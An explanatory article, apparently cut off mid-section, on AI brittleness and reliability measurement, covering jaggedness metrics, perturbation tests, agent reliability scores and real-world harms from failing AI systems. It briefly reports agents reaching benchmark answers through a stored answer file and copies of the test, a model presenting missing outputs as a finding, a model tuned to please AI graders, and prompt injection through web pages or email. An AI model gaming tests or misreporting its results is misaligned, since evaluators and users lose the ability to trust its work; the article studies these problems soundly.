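# AI Brittleness: How AI Ethics and AI Safety Researchers Read the Same Evidence

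## What brittleness is, and who disagrees about it

Brittleness in artificial intelligence is a sharp drop in a system's performance, or a sharp change in its behaviour, after a small change that should not matter, such as a reworded question or an irrelevant extra sentence. The problem is old, but it matters more now because systems that fail in this way also do expert work. Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety both study the harm AI can do, but they disagree about what the same failures mean.

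GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI released in September 2026, illustrates the contrast. It scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and it had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. The research group Epoch AI then gave Astra a routine task from its own staff's work, a small pilot experiment on other language models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra set the token budget (the cap on how much text each model could produce) so low that 22% of the runs ended without any answer. Astra then wrote up the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, a mistake that most supervisors would expect a new research assistant to catch.

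### Low, uneven and unstable

Strictly speaking, the botched experiment is not a case of brittleness. Nobody reworded the assignment to see whether the result changed, and one bad run isn't enough to predict the next. People use "brittleness" loosely for three different things, which Epoch's tests help distinguish.

Low average ability is the simplest problem to distinguish from brittleness, because a system can have a mediocre average and still perform consistently. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the lead in that round, meeting 65% of the rubric items that Epoch applies to its human employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over.

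Jaggedness means that a system performs very differently on tasks that look equally hard to people. Epoch's models did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up a house style from examples. A capability peak is an area where a system matches or exceeds human experts while remaining weak in others.

Brittleness is one kind of unstable behaviour on a single task, and variation between identical runs is another. Both fall under reliability, which means how consistently, robustly and predictably a system behaves, and how bad its failures are, rather than how often it succeeds on average. Suppose two systems each average 70% on a ten-question test. One gets the same seven questions right every time, so its users can learn not to rely on it for the other three. The other gets any given question right seven times in ten, so its users never know which answer to trust.

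Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose a way to put a number on unevenness. For each task *i* they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ*, and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*, which measures how much people differ from one another. They cap the result, for instance at 3 in either direction, so that one wildly superhuman score does not swamp the rest:

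*zᵢ* = max(−3, min(3, (*xᵢ* − *μᵢ*) / *σᵢ*))

The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of these values over all *N* tasks, where *z̄* is their mean:

*J* = √( (1/*N*) Σ (*zᵢ* − *z̄*)² )

Their worked example uses two tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on competition mathematics and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives a mean of 0.49 and a *J* of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, so the mean rose to 1.38 and *J* fell to 0.91. The newer model improved on both tests, and its scores were more even because the weaker skill improved more. Two tests are far too few to establish a trend, and Morris and colleagues use them only to illustrate the method.

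The formula doesn't capture a system's overall ability or its consistency between runs. A system that trails people by the same margin on every task has a *J* of zero, however bad it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 41% on the visual puzzles gives the same *z* whether the model solves the same puzzles on each run or different ones. The formula also compares models with people, who are uneven too, so a model counts as jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from ours.

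Current models' strengths and weaknesses differ a good deal from people's. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra across computer vision. It scored 92.5 on mathematics problems involving images, where people score 78.7, but 77.0 on visual recognition, where people score 98.9. Within medicine, it scored 86.0 on understanding medical images and 23.8 on microscopy and pathology. Some of these weaknesses are less severe than they look, though. In the robot tasks of *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra succeeded every time on one counting task that people managed 80% of the time, but only 28% of the time at picking highlighted objects, where people managed 92%. A single correction for the picking task raised Astra's success rate from 28% to 100%.

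### Why ability is uneven

Hans Moravec noted in 1988 that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation compared with low-level perception, which people find effortless. The phrase "jagged frontier" came later, in 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and co-authors studied how AI affected the productivity of knowledge workers. As Morris and colleagues summarize it, they found that how hard a task seemed to people did not predict whether AI could do it. Mollick recalls in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that they wanted a name for this mismatch with human intuition.

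Helen Toner gives the fullest informal account of the causes in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025. Toner, who works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, names four sources of unevenness.

One is how easily anyone can check an answer. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a problem many times, something scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Software tests and mathematical answers provide a clear score, so models have improved quickly at code and mathematics. There is no such score for business strategy, where nobody can tell for years whether a plan was good, or for working out which summer camps will suit three children with different friends. Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic about such systems, called the model impressive in *Hot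 take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and expected it too to do best where answers are verifiable. Epoch's results fit that expectation, as does a complaint about the November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly and poor at working out what the user wanted.

Checkability cannot be the whole explanation. Software is among the easiest kinds of work to check, yet Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra trailed Fable 5.1 on Epoch's software index, 164 to 167, while setting a record on its mathematics index. Companies' choices about what to work on presumably matter too. Mollick argues that laboratories concentrate on whichever weakness is holding their systems back, and that the weakness can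 then disappear suddenly, as happened with mathematics.

Toner also asks whether a user can give the model the context it needs. A code base is the ideal case, because it is already text. The job of a colleague of hers, who manages research grants at Georgetown, is at the other extreme. It involves several clumsy web portals, guidance documents that are partly out of date, and knowing whom to email and whom to telephone. Little of that exists in a form anyone could paste into a chat window. Models can also miss context that does exist as text. *LifeVal* (2026) tested OpenAI models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra on 169 personal consumer tasks, and the most stable type of failure across them was wrong information or a wrong recommendation. The models often missed key facts in personal conversations. Mollick adds that, unlike the grants manager, language models do not permanently learn a new task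 from doing it.

How much brittleness matters also depends on whether someone is trying to make the system fail. A scientist using a model in their own laboratory has no opponent, but a shop's AI assistant on the open web has many, and a military system has an enemy with every incentive to break it. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or email that the model will read, an attack called prompt injection. A wording that makes the model fail once in ten thousand ordinary conversations hardly bothers the scientist, but an attacker will look for that wording and use it every time. Brittleness on single tasks therefore leads to unevenness between industries, because some face far more attackers than others.

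Toner's remaining source is the divide between physical and purely mental work. Some chemistry suits robots, because a machine can mix a powder and measure its properties, but her husband's kind involves building a part, finding that it doesn't quite work, and building another. In September 2026 three researchers connected language models to a rented Toyota Corolla and had them drive a cone course in a car park. Lynn Walford (2026) writes in *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude But Still Ain't Waymo* that the car moved in short lurches. According to Hi-News.ru's *Впервые нейросети посадили за руль настоящего автомобиля. Доехала только одна* (2026), only GPT-6 Astra finished of the four models that tried, and a person sat at the wheel in case of trouble. Waymo spent years building its taxis for this one job, and they already carry passengers with no safety driver, so the weakness is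 specific to general-purpose models.

None of these four is a permanent barrier, and Toner says explicitly that AI could be very disruptive soon even if jaggedness lasts. She is interested in the order in which abilities arrive. Others expect AI to overcome its weak areas, for example once it can automate the research needed to fix them. Morris and colleagues think jaggedness will probably last but allow that it may be a product of the current moment.

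Brittleness has changed character. Mollick (2026), who used Anthropic's November model before its launch, argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the gaps are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations (confident false statements). When he asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, its first version was accurate but joyless and its second was a children's game with bells. The model fixed each problem in minutes but had noticed neither itself. Epoch's token-budget example, a cruder error by a model two months older, shows that simple errors had not disappeared by the autumn. Models also still fell short on ordinary work, as Kelly Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of the six models she discusses, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for employees. However, Epoch had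 by then dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time and staff had started using it for that job.

### The two research communities

AI ethics is research centred on harms to people from deployed systems, such as unfairness, error, lack of recourse and concentrated power. It developed in the 2010s at the intersection of computer science, law and the social sciences. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 audit of commercial software that classifies faces by gender is a landmark in the field. Researchers typically study whether a system works equally well for different groups, who can appeal against its decisions, or whose data and labour went into it. They also study misinformation, privacy, copyright and energy use. The field's best-known venue is the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, or FAccT.

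AI safety research centres on the severe harm that increasingly capable systems could cause through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) laid out many of the field's founding ideas, and a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and co-authors on unintended, harmful behaviour set much of its early technical agenda. The field's central problem is alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its designers and users intend. Researchers also test whether models could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and look for ways to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisors. They publish at machine-learning conferences, on online forums, and through AI companies and government institutes.

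The line between the two fields is blurry. In late 2022, while on leave at OpenAI to work on safety, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson admitted that months earlier he had thought their names meant nearly the same thing. Olle Häggström (2024) tells this story in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. Häggström, a mathematician who has tried to work in both fields and places himself mostly on the safety side, advises against the common shorthand of "near-term" and "long-term" issues, because many experts now expect the supposedly long-term events within years. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that work on bias, misinformation and privacy is safety research because it aims to reduce harm from AI, even though safety researchers often treat it as marginal. Many researchers belong to both fields. Many others belong to neither, such as Rasheed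 and colleagues, who wrote their tests of Astra for specialists in computer vision.

### The two readings

Many AI ethics scholars see unreliable systems as the main harm AI does today. Companies and public bodies use these systems for medical questions, job applications and benefit claims, and the people who depend on the answers suffer when one is wrong or changes with the wording of the input. These scholars also see the failures as evidence that companies oversell their products, and they think talk of machines taking over adds to the hype. Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström counts among the AI ethicists, has called the existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story".

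Many AI safety researchers reply that a system can be dangerous without being good at everything. It could cause a disaster by excelling in a few areas, such as hacking, biology or AI research, even if it still miscounts objects in a photograph. These researchers also worry about value brittleness, where a model's trained good behaviour fails in new situations, when a request is reworded, or after further training. They see a model that refuses a harmful request in testing but agrees to it under pressure as a danger in its own right, and one that grows with the model's abilities.

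## How brittleness is measured and what recent tests found

Researchers measure brittleness with perturbation tests. They take a task with a known answer, reword it or add an incidental detail, and compare a system's results on the two versions. In the best-known example, from Apple, the system must work out how many kiwis Oliver has after three days of picking. He picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The incidental detail is that five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly smaller than average.

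The small kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) gave the question to OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B. Both models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

### The kiwi test

The Apple team started from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. Because the set is public, the answers may have been in a model's training data, and a high score may partly reflect memorization. The team therefore turned 100 of the problems into templates, replacing names and numbers with variables and adding conditions to keep the problems sensible, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They filled in each template 50 times to produce 5,000 new problems, which made 50 versions of the same 100-question test.

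They ran 25 models on these editions. They then made some problems harder by adding clauses that really do change the calculation. For the kiwi version they added a clause that looks relevant but isn't. A selection of the scores, in percent:

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two relevant clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
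| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

New names and numbers barely affected GPT-4o but lowered the scores of some smaller models by several points. Small models' scores also varied a lot between editions of the test, with about 15 points between Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst. The irrelevant clause lowered every model's score. Difficulty can't explain the drop for o1-preview, which still did well on problems with two extra steps of calculation but scored 15 points lower when the irrelevant clause was added. One problem asked what a shopper should pay now and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year before. Because of that remark, o1-preview wrongly took 10% off the bill.

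Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that the models were reproducing steps they had seen in training rather than reasoning logically. But their results contain two separate effects, and one has since held up better than the other.

### Which drops held up

The drop in accuracy from changing names and numbers is the weaker finding. The test used only 100 original problems, so o1-preview's fall from 96.0% to 92.7% amounts to about three questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results on this point would not be significant under a different but defensible statistical test.

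Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran this part of the experiment on 20 of the models, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Because fifty variants of one hard problem are not independent pieces of evidence, the researchers used a statistical model that gives each template its own baseline difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 models then showed a significant change. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, although the Apple team had tried to keep them close, and this difference accounted for four of the eight cases. For five of the eight, the effect lost significance whenever the researchers rewrote the worked examples that precede each question, so the original result was itself somewhat sensitive to wording. A non-significant result doesn't prove that a model is robust, since a sample this small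 could easily miss a drop of two or three points.

Chance cannot account for GPT-4o's 32-point fall on the irrelevant clauses, but there is a dispute about whether the clauses were really irrelevant. Apple never released that part of its data, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, used new clauses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in the same style. With all 945 usable clauses, the drop was almost the same as in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant. Many of the others could reasonably change the answer. In one, a later review found that three of a basketball player's three-point baskets were two-pointers, which most people would take into account. On the problems with the 117 irrelevant clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the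 losses was distinguishable from zero.

GPT-4o's result is the most informative because the replication used the version that was current in 2024, so the difference must come from the questions and not from improvements to the model. Some of the well-known drop, perhaps most of it, probably came from models guessing that a detail was in the question for a reason.

However, the replication relied on a language model, GPT-5.5, to decide which clauses were irrelevant, and it threw out 88% of them. If GPT-5.5 tends to misread the same clauses as other models, it will have called those clauses ambiguous and removed the questions that models fail. Opus, as a second judge, kept 36% of the clauses, and there was still no measurable drop. This supports the replication's result, but the two judges often disagreed and neither is human. With only 117 questions, a score of 95% also has a margin of error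 of about four points either way. The argument that the clauses are ambiguous also fits some of Apple's problems better than others. Someone who mentions that some kiwis are small might be hinting that they don't count, but a question about today's bill isn't ambiguous in that way.

Plain rewording has had smaller effects on mathematics. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), a test of linguistic variations, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was unaffected (96.1% before and 96.4% after), while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 94.6% to 91.2% and a Claude Opus model from 75.4% to 72.1%. The worst-affected open models lost around five or six points. These drops are real but far smaller than those of 2024. None of these studies covers a model from the second half of 2026.

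### From exam questions to agents

Performance on school arithmetic is a poor guide to how well systems book flights or edit databases. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser, and it can go wrong at any step. The most thorough attempt to measure this is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by a Princeton group (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The paper borrows its approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where an average success rate would never be enough to certify a machine. The blog post *New Paper* gives the example of a reactor's protection system, which has to respond identically every time conditions call for a shutdown.

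They divide reliability into four dimensions and measure these with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Behaviour on identical runs | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
| Robustness | Performance when conditions change | Accuracy under tool faults; under changed data formats; under rewording |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches results | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
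| Safety | Harm when something goes wrong | Share of tasks with no rule broken; severity of violations |

The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One set of tasks was GAIA, 165 questions that require an assistant to search the web, open files or run code. The other was τ-bench, in which the agent plays an airline's customer-service representative and a second model plays the customer. An agent passes a τ-bench task only if the booking database ends up in exactly the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used the remaining 26.

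Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The group set the temperature (the setting for deliberate randomness) to zero where the provider allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the hardware and the load on the provider's servers.

For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. One version of a question about a capital city's population ended with "latest census pls". For the fault test, software disrupted a fifth of tool calls to imitate timeouts, server errors and lost connections. A third test renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the transcripts for broken rules, such as issuing a wrong refund or skipping an identity check.

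Each robustness metric is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 68% when users type carelessly scores 0.85.

Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score measure predictability. Calibration compares stated confidence with actual success, so an agent that says it is 80% sure should be right 80% of the time. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that solves 70% of its tasks and says "70%" after every one is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its user can tell how many answers are wrong but not which ones. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number,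 using the squared gap between confidence and result.

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The group excludes safety because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that breaks a rule in 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5 on a scale up to 1, gets a high safety score of 0.97, even if one of the violations leaked a customer record.

### Consistency is not quality

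Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it tries the same task. If *pₜ* is the share of runs in which the agent solves task *t*, and there are *T* tasks, the score is

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*pₜ* − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is the same as (2*p* − 1)². With five runs, a task can receive only three scores:

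| Runs solved out of five | Score for the task |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

An agent that solves a task in 80% of runs therefore scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, while one that always fails scores a perfect 1, because the formula measures only whether runs agree. In the earlier example of two systems that both average 70%, the steady one scores 1 and the erratic one scores 0.16 in the long run.

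Consistency is useful only alongside accuracy. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard, the least accurate of the 15 agents had an outcome consistency of 0.80, but it solved only 16.7% of its tasks and mostly failed the same ones repeatedly. GPT-5.5 had a lower consistency of 0.71 but solved 71.1%. One measure that combines the two is pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, as opposed to pass@k, the chance that at least one does.

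High consistency isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time.

The first version of the paper used a variance formula meant for estimating a wider population from a sample, so every task without a unanimous outcome scored zero for consistency. Four successes in five runs scored no higher than three. Outside readers spotted the mistake, and the final version corrects it, so consistency figures from the early preprint are wrong. The corrected formula slightly overstates consistency. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 over five runs instead of 0, because short series of coin tosses often come out lopsided. The Princeton team accepts this because the aim was to describe the runs that took place.

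### What improved and what didn't

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose quickly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The group suggests that GAIA's open-ended tasks offer more ways to fail.

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy needs care because the two use different scales. Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, accuracy runs from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. An agent that starts at 0.69 reliability has much less room to rise than one that starts at 16.7% accuracy. The two measures are also related, since the six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate. The data do show that the parts of reliability changed at very different speeds.

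Calibration improved noticeably, and Claude models were the best calibrated. Some of that gain comes automatically with higher accuracy. An agent that always reports 90% confidence is off by 60 points when it solves 30% of its tasks and by only 10 when it solves 80%, even though its confidence is no more informative. Every agent was still badly overconfident on τ-bench, and only the newer Claude models had begun to improve.

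The latest models also broke far fewer customer service rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations.

Discrimination, which measures how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, rose somewhat on τ-bench, but for most models, keeping only the highest-confidence answers would still have worked no better there than picking at random. On GAIA, discrimination stagnated, and in some recent models it got worse. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, at 80.0%, had an average discrimination score of 0.54 across the two benchmarks, barely better than guessing. This is a problem for anyone who plans to have people check only the low-confidence answers.

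Consistency hardly changed. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but perform them in a different order, and the cost of a GAIA task could vary widely between attempts. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to reach a solution. Consistency also depends heavily on the kind of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench, where scores are generally higher.

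Surprisingly, the 15 agents on the dashboard handled technical faults better than reworded instructions. On average, they kept about 97% of their accuracy under technical faults and about 86% when GPT-4o reworded the instructions. Most of the loss from rewording was on GAIA. A τ-bench agent has a limited set of actions, so a reworded request to change a flight still leads to much the same steps, whereas a GAIA agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and move further from its original path with every step.

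The contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because the rewording affected every task while the fault test was mild. In the published procedure, the software that causes a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail in only about one case in ten. If the software follows that description, roughly 2% of tool calls ended in an error that the agent had to handle, not the nominal 20%.

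Two agents with equal accuracy can still differ greatly in how easy they are to work with. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model that never fails would also be perfectly consistent, but they point out that no model is close to that on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

### How far the results reach

Two benchmarks are a narrow base for claims about agents in general. The clean part of τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so each is worth almost four percentage points. The group also used just one scaffold per benchmark, which is the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it. A better scaffold might catch errors or retry failed steps, and the study can't separate such effects from the model's own behaviour. The zero-temperature setting may have made some agents look steadier than they are in normal use.

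The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgment. GPT-4o is much older than the best agents it assessed, and it can miss a violation or flag one that isn't there. Rabanser and colleagues list this as a limitation and plan to check the scores against human judgments.

While auditing its GAIA setup, the Princeton group found that agents could reach the correct answers in a file stored next to the task, and that some had gone straight to websites that host copies of the test. The group closed these loopholes for the final version. A perturbation test means little if the system can look up the answer, because a rephrased question still has the same answer.

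The results also don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which came out after the study's newest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was released in May 2026. The trend up to May gives some reason to expect that these later models are more accurate and better calibrated but not much more consistent. Consistency may have improved, though, since calibration was also once weak and improved within a couple of years.

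Reliability engineers would go further and say that the old scores are not evidence of a new model's reliability. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence gathered under those conditions. When the model, the prompt or a tool changes, the affected parts need retesting. They also want engineers to record how much a system is used, because ten failures in a hundred tasks is far worse than ten in a million. In their view, an agent that stops and asks for help when it lacks information has behaved reliably, but a right answer reached through faulty reasoning is a failure.

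Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the Princeton metrics fall short of the classical engineering standard for reliability, which is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Nobody can yet list the conditions for a general-purpose agent, since users may ask for anything, and it is often unclear whether an agent has failed when it reaches the right result by breaking a rule. The twelve scores compare agents on the same set of tasks, but they do not give the probability that an agent will work a week at an airline's service desk without a serious mistake.

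## The ethics reading: unreliable systems harm people now

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that debates about whether an AI system is fair, transparent or accountable tend to skip the earlier question of whether it works at all.

It matters to ask whether a product works before asking whether it is fair, because a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms. Michigan's MiDAS algorithm falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Anyone who asked only whether MiDAS treated different groups equally would have assumed that it could detect fraud.

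This is also a criticism of AI ethics, and Raji and colleagues presented it at FAccT, the field's own conference. Much fairness research looks for the best balance between fairness and accuracy, which assumes the system has some accuracy to give up. Audits of hiring software usually check the four-fifths rule, under which each protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's. They rarely check whether the scores predict who will do the job well. Software that picked applicants at random would normally satisfy the rule but be useless to the employer. Similarly, explaining to rejected applicants how to raise their scores helps only if the scores measure something. Raji and colleagues make the same criticism of people who fear losing control of very capable machines, a worry they called extremely premature in 2022.

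### Four kinds of failure

Raji and three colleagues started from a database of more than 800 AI controversies that journalists had helped to compile. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed and someone had reported harm, and they sorted the types of failure into four groups. The cases show how many different ways AI products can fail, but not what share of products fail, because the collection leaves out the ones that worked.

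Some products attempt an impossible task. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that they said could infer criminality from a person's face without racial bias. Critics replied that the only plausible link between a face and a criminal record comes from biased decisions about whom to treat as a criminal, so better engineering could not make the software work. Predictive policing is a less obvious example. Forecasting crime would require accurate records of where and when crimes happen, but police records also reflect which victims come forward and where officers patrol.

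Engineering failures come from bad decisions during development. After the BBC found in 2014 that some foreign students were having other people sit their English exams, the Educational Testing Service, which ran the exams, used voice recognition to look for stand-ins and classed 58% of 58,459 British tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, lacked the expertise to check these results but began cancelling visas anyway. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. At those rates, between about 340 and 10,200 of the tests classed as invalid would have been wrongly classified. Some 12,500 people appealed their immigration decisions and 3,600 won, only a fraction of them by disproving the allegation of cheating.

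Other systems fail after deployment, in conditions their designers did not plan for. The quality of a photograph strongly affects whether face recognition returns a likely match, yet police in Las Vegas used unsuitable pictures in almost half of their searches in one year. Raji and colleagues also cite a Google search feature that could not handle the word "not". When someone asked what to do during a seizure, it returned a list of things not to do.

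Communication failures are false or misleading claims about what a product can do. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California ran photographs of members of Congress through Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, at its default setting. The service falsely matched 28 of them to police mugshots, and people of colour were over-represented among the errors. Amazon answered that police should accept only matches with 95% or 99% confidence. But its own marketing had used 80% or 85%, and at least one police customer said it had not known to change the setting.

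Few of these failures are brittleness in the strict sense, although face recognition that depends on photo quality comes close. The ethics argument therefore includes failures that perturbation tests don't measure.

### From bad data to lost care

A wrong output harms people only when someone acts on it. Typically, someone claims that a system is competent, an organization buys it and cuts back human checks, the system makes a wrong decision about a person, and that person has no effective way to contest it. Idaho's attempt to automate disability benefits, which Raji and colleagues describe, went through nearly all of these steps.

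In 2011 Idaho set out to build a formula to limit how much assistance each person with a developmental or intellectual disability could receive through Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. The formula relied on the claim that historical records could predict what people would need, but the records contained so many entry errors and nonsensical figures that the developers threw out two-thirds of them before deriving it. Idaho built the system itself, so there was no sale at which a customer might have demanded evidence that it worked.

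People then reported sudden, drastic cuts to their allowances. The officials who reviewed appeals were the remaining human check, but they believed they lacked the authority and expertise to question the formula's results. When the ACLU of Idaho asked how the state had calculated the limits, the state said the method was a trade secret. The flaws became known only after the people affected brought a class action and a court ordered the state to disclose the algorithm.

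Bad administration arguably did as much damage here as bad software. An official with the power to overrule the formula would have limited the harm, however poor the data. But Raji and colleagues count a missing appeals process as a defect of the system, because engineers know that some errors will get through and should plan for them.

### Arrests, court filings and research papers

A required human check can also fail in practice. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face recognition match. According to Osorio's complaint, the department's policy treats such a match only as a lead, but the detective did not adequately verify who Osorio was. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective go ahead (ID Tech, *Judge Lets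 Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, used face recognition to link Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, to bank fraud in their city (Ratanpal, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, 2026). US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four young children, and she spent six months in jail, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Lipps said she had never been to North Dakota, and her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crime. The police chief later admitted errors in the investigation, but Ratanpal quotes Lipps's lawyer as saying that nobody has formally cleared her name. She is now suing for $10 million.

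CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) describes another case and reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That number is small, but it can include only known cases, and a person in jail may never learn that software identified them.

Language models have produced many more errors, though less severe ones. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, now keeps a database of court cases involving such inventions. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). A separate British count by the barrister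 Matthew Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

Charlotin doesn't think these numbers are large, all things considered. But it also matters who makes the mistakes. More than 800 of the cases involve licensed lawyers, but most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Many of these people use a chatbot because they can't get a lawyer, so they are also the least able to notice that a case is fake.

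*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of such errors outside the courts. The researchers checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers against databases of published work. Some references fail to match for innocent reasons, such as odd formatting, so the researchers took the failure rate from before language models as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21% of references in a biology archive to 1.91% in a social science one. They projected about 147,000 invented references across four archives for the whole of 2025. The invented references were spread thinly over many papers, which suggests that ordinary authors accepted some of a model's suggestions without looking them up.

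### What a human check is worth

If a system makes *N* decisions with an error rate *e*, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors, the number of wrong decisions that reach people is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

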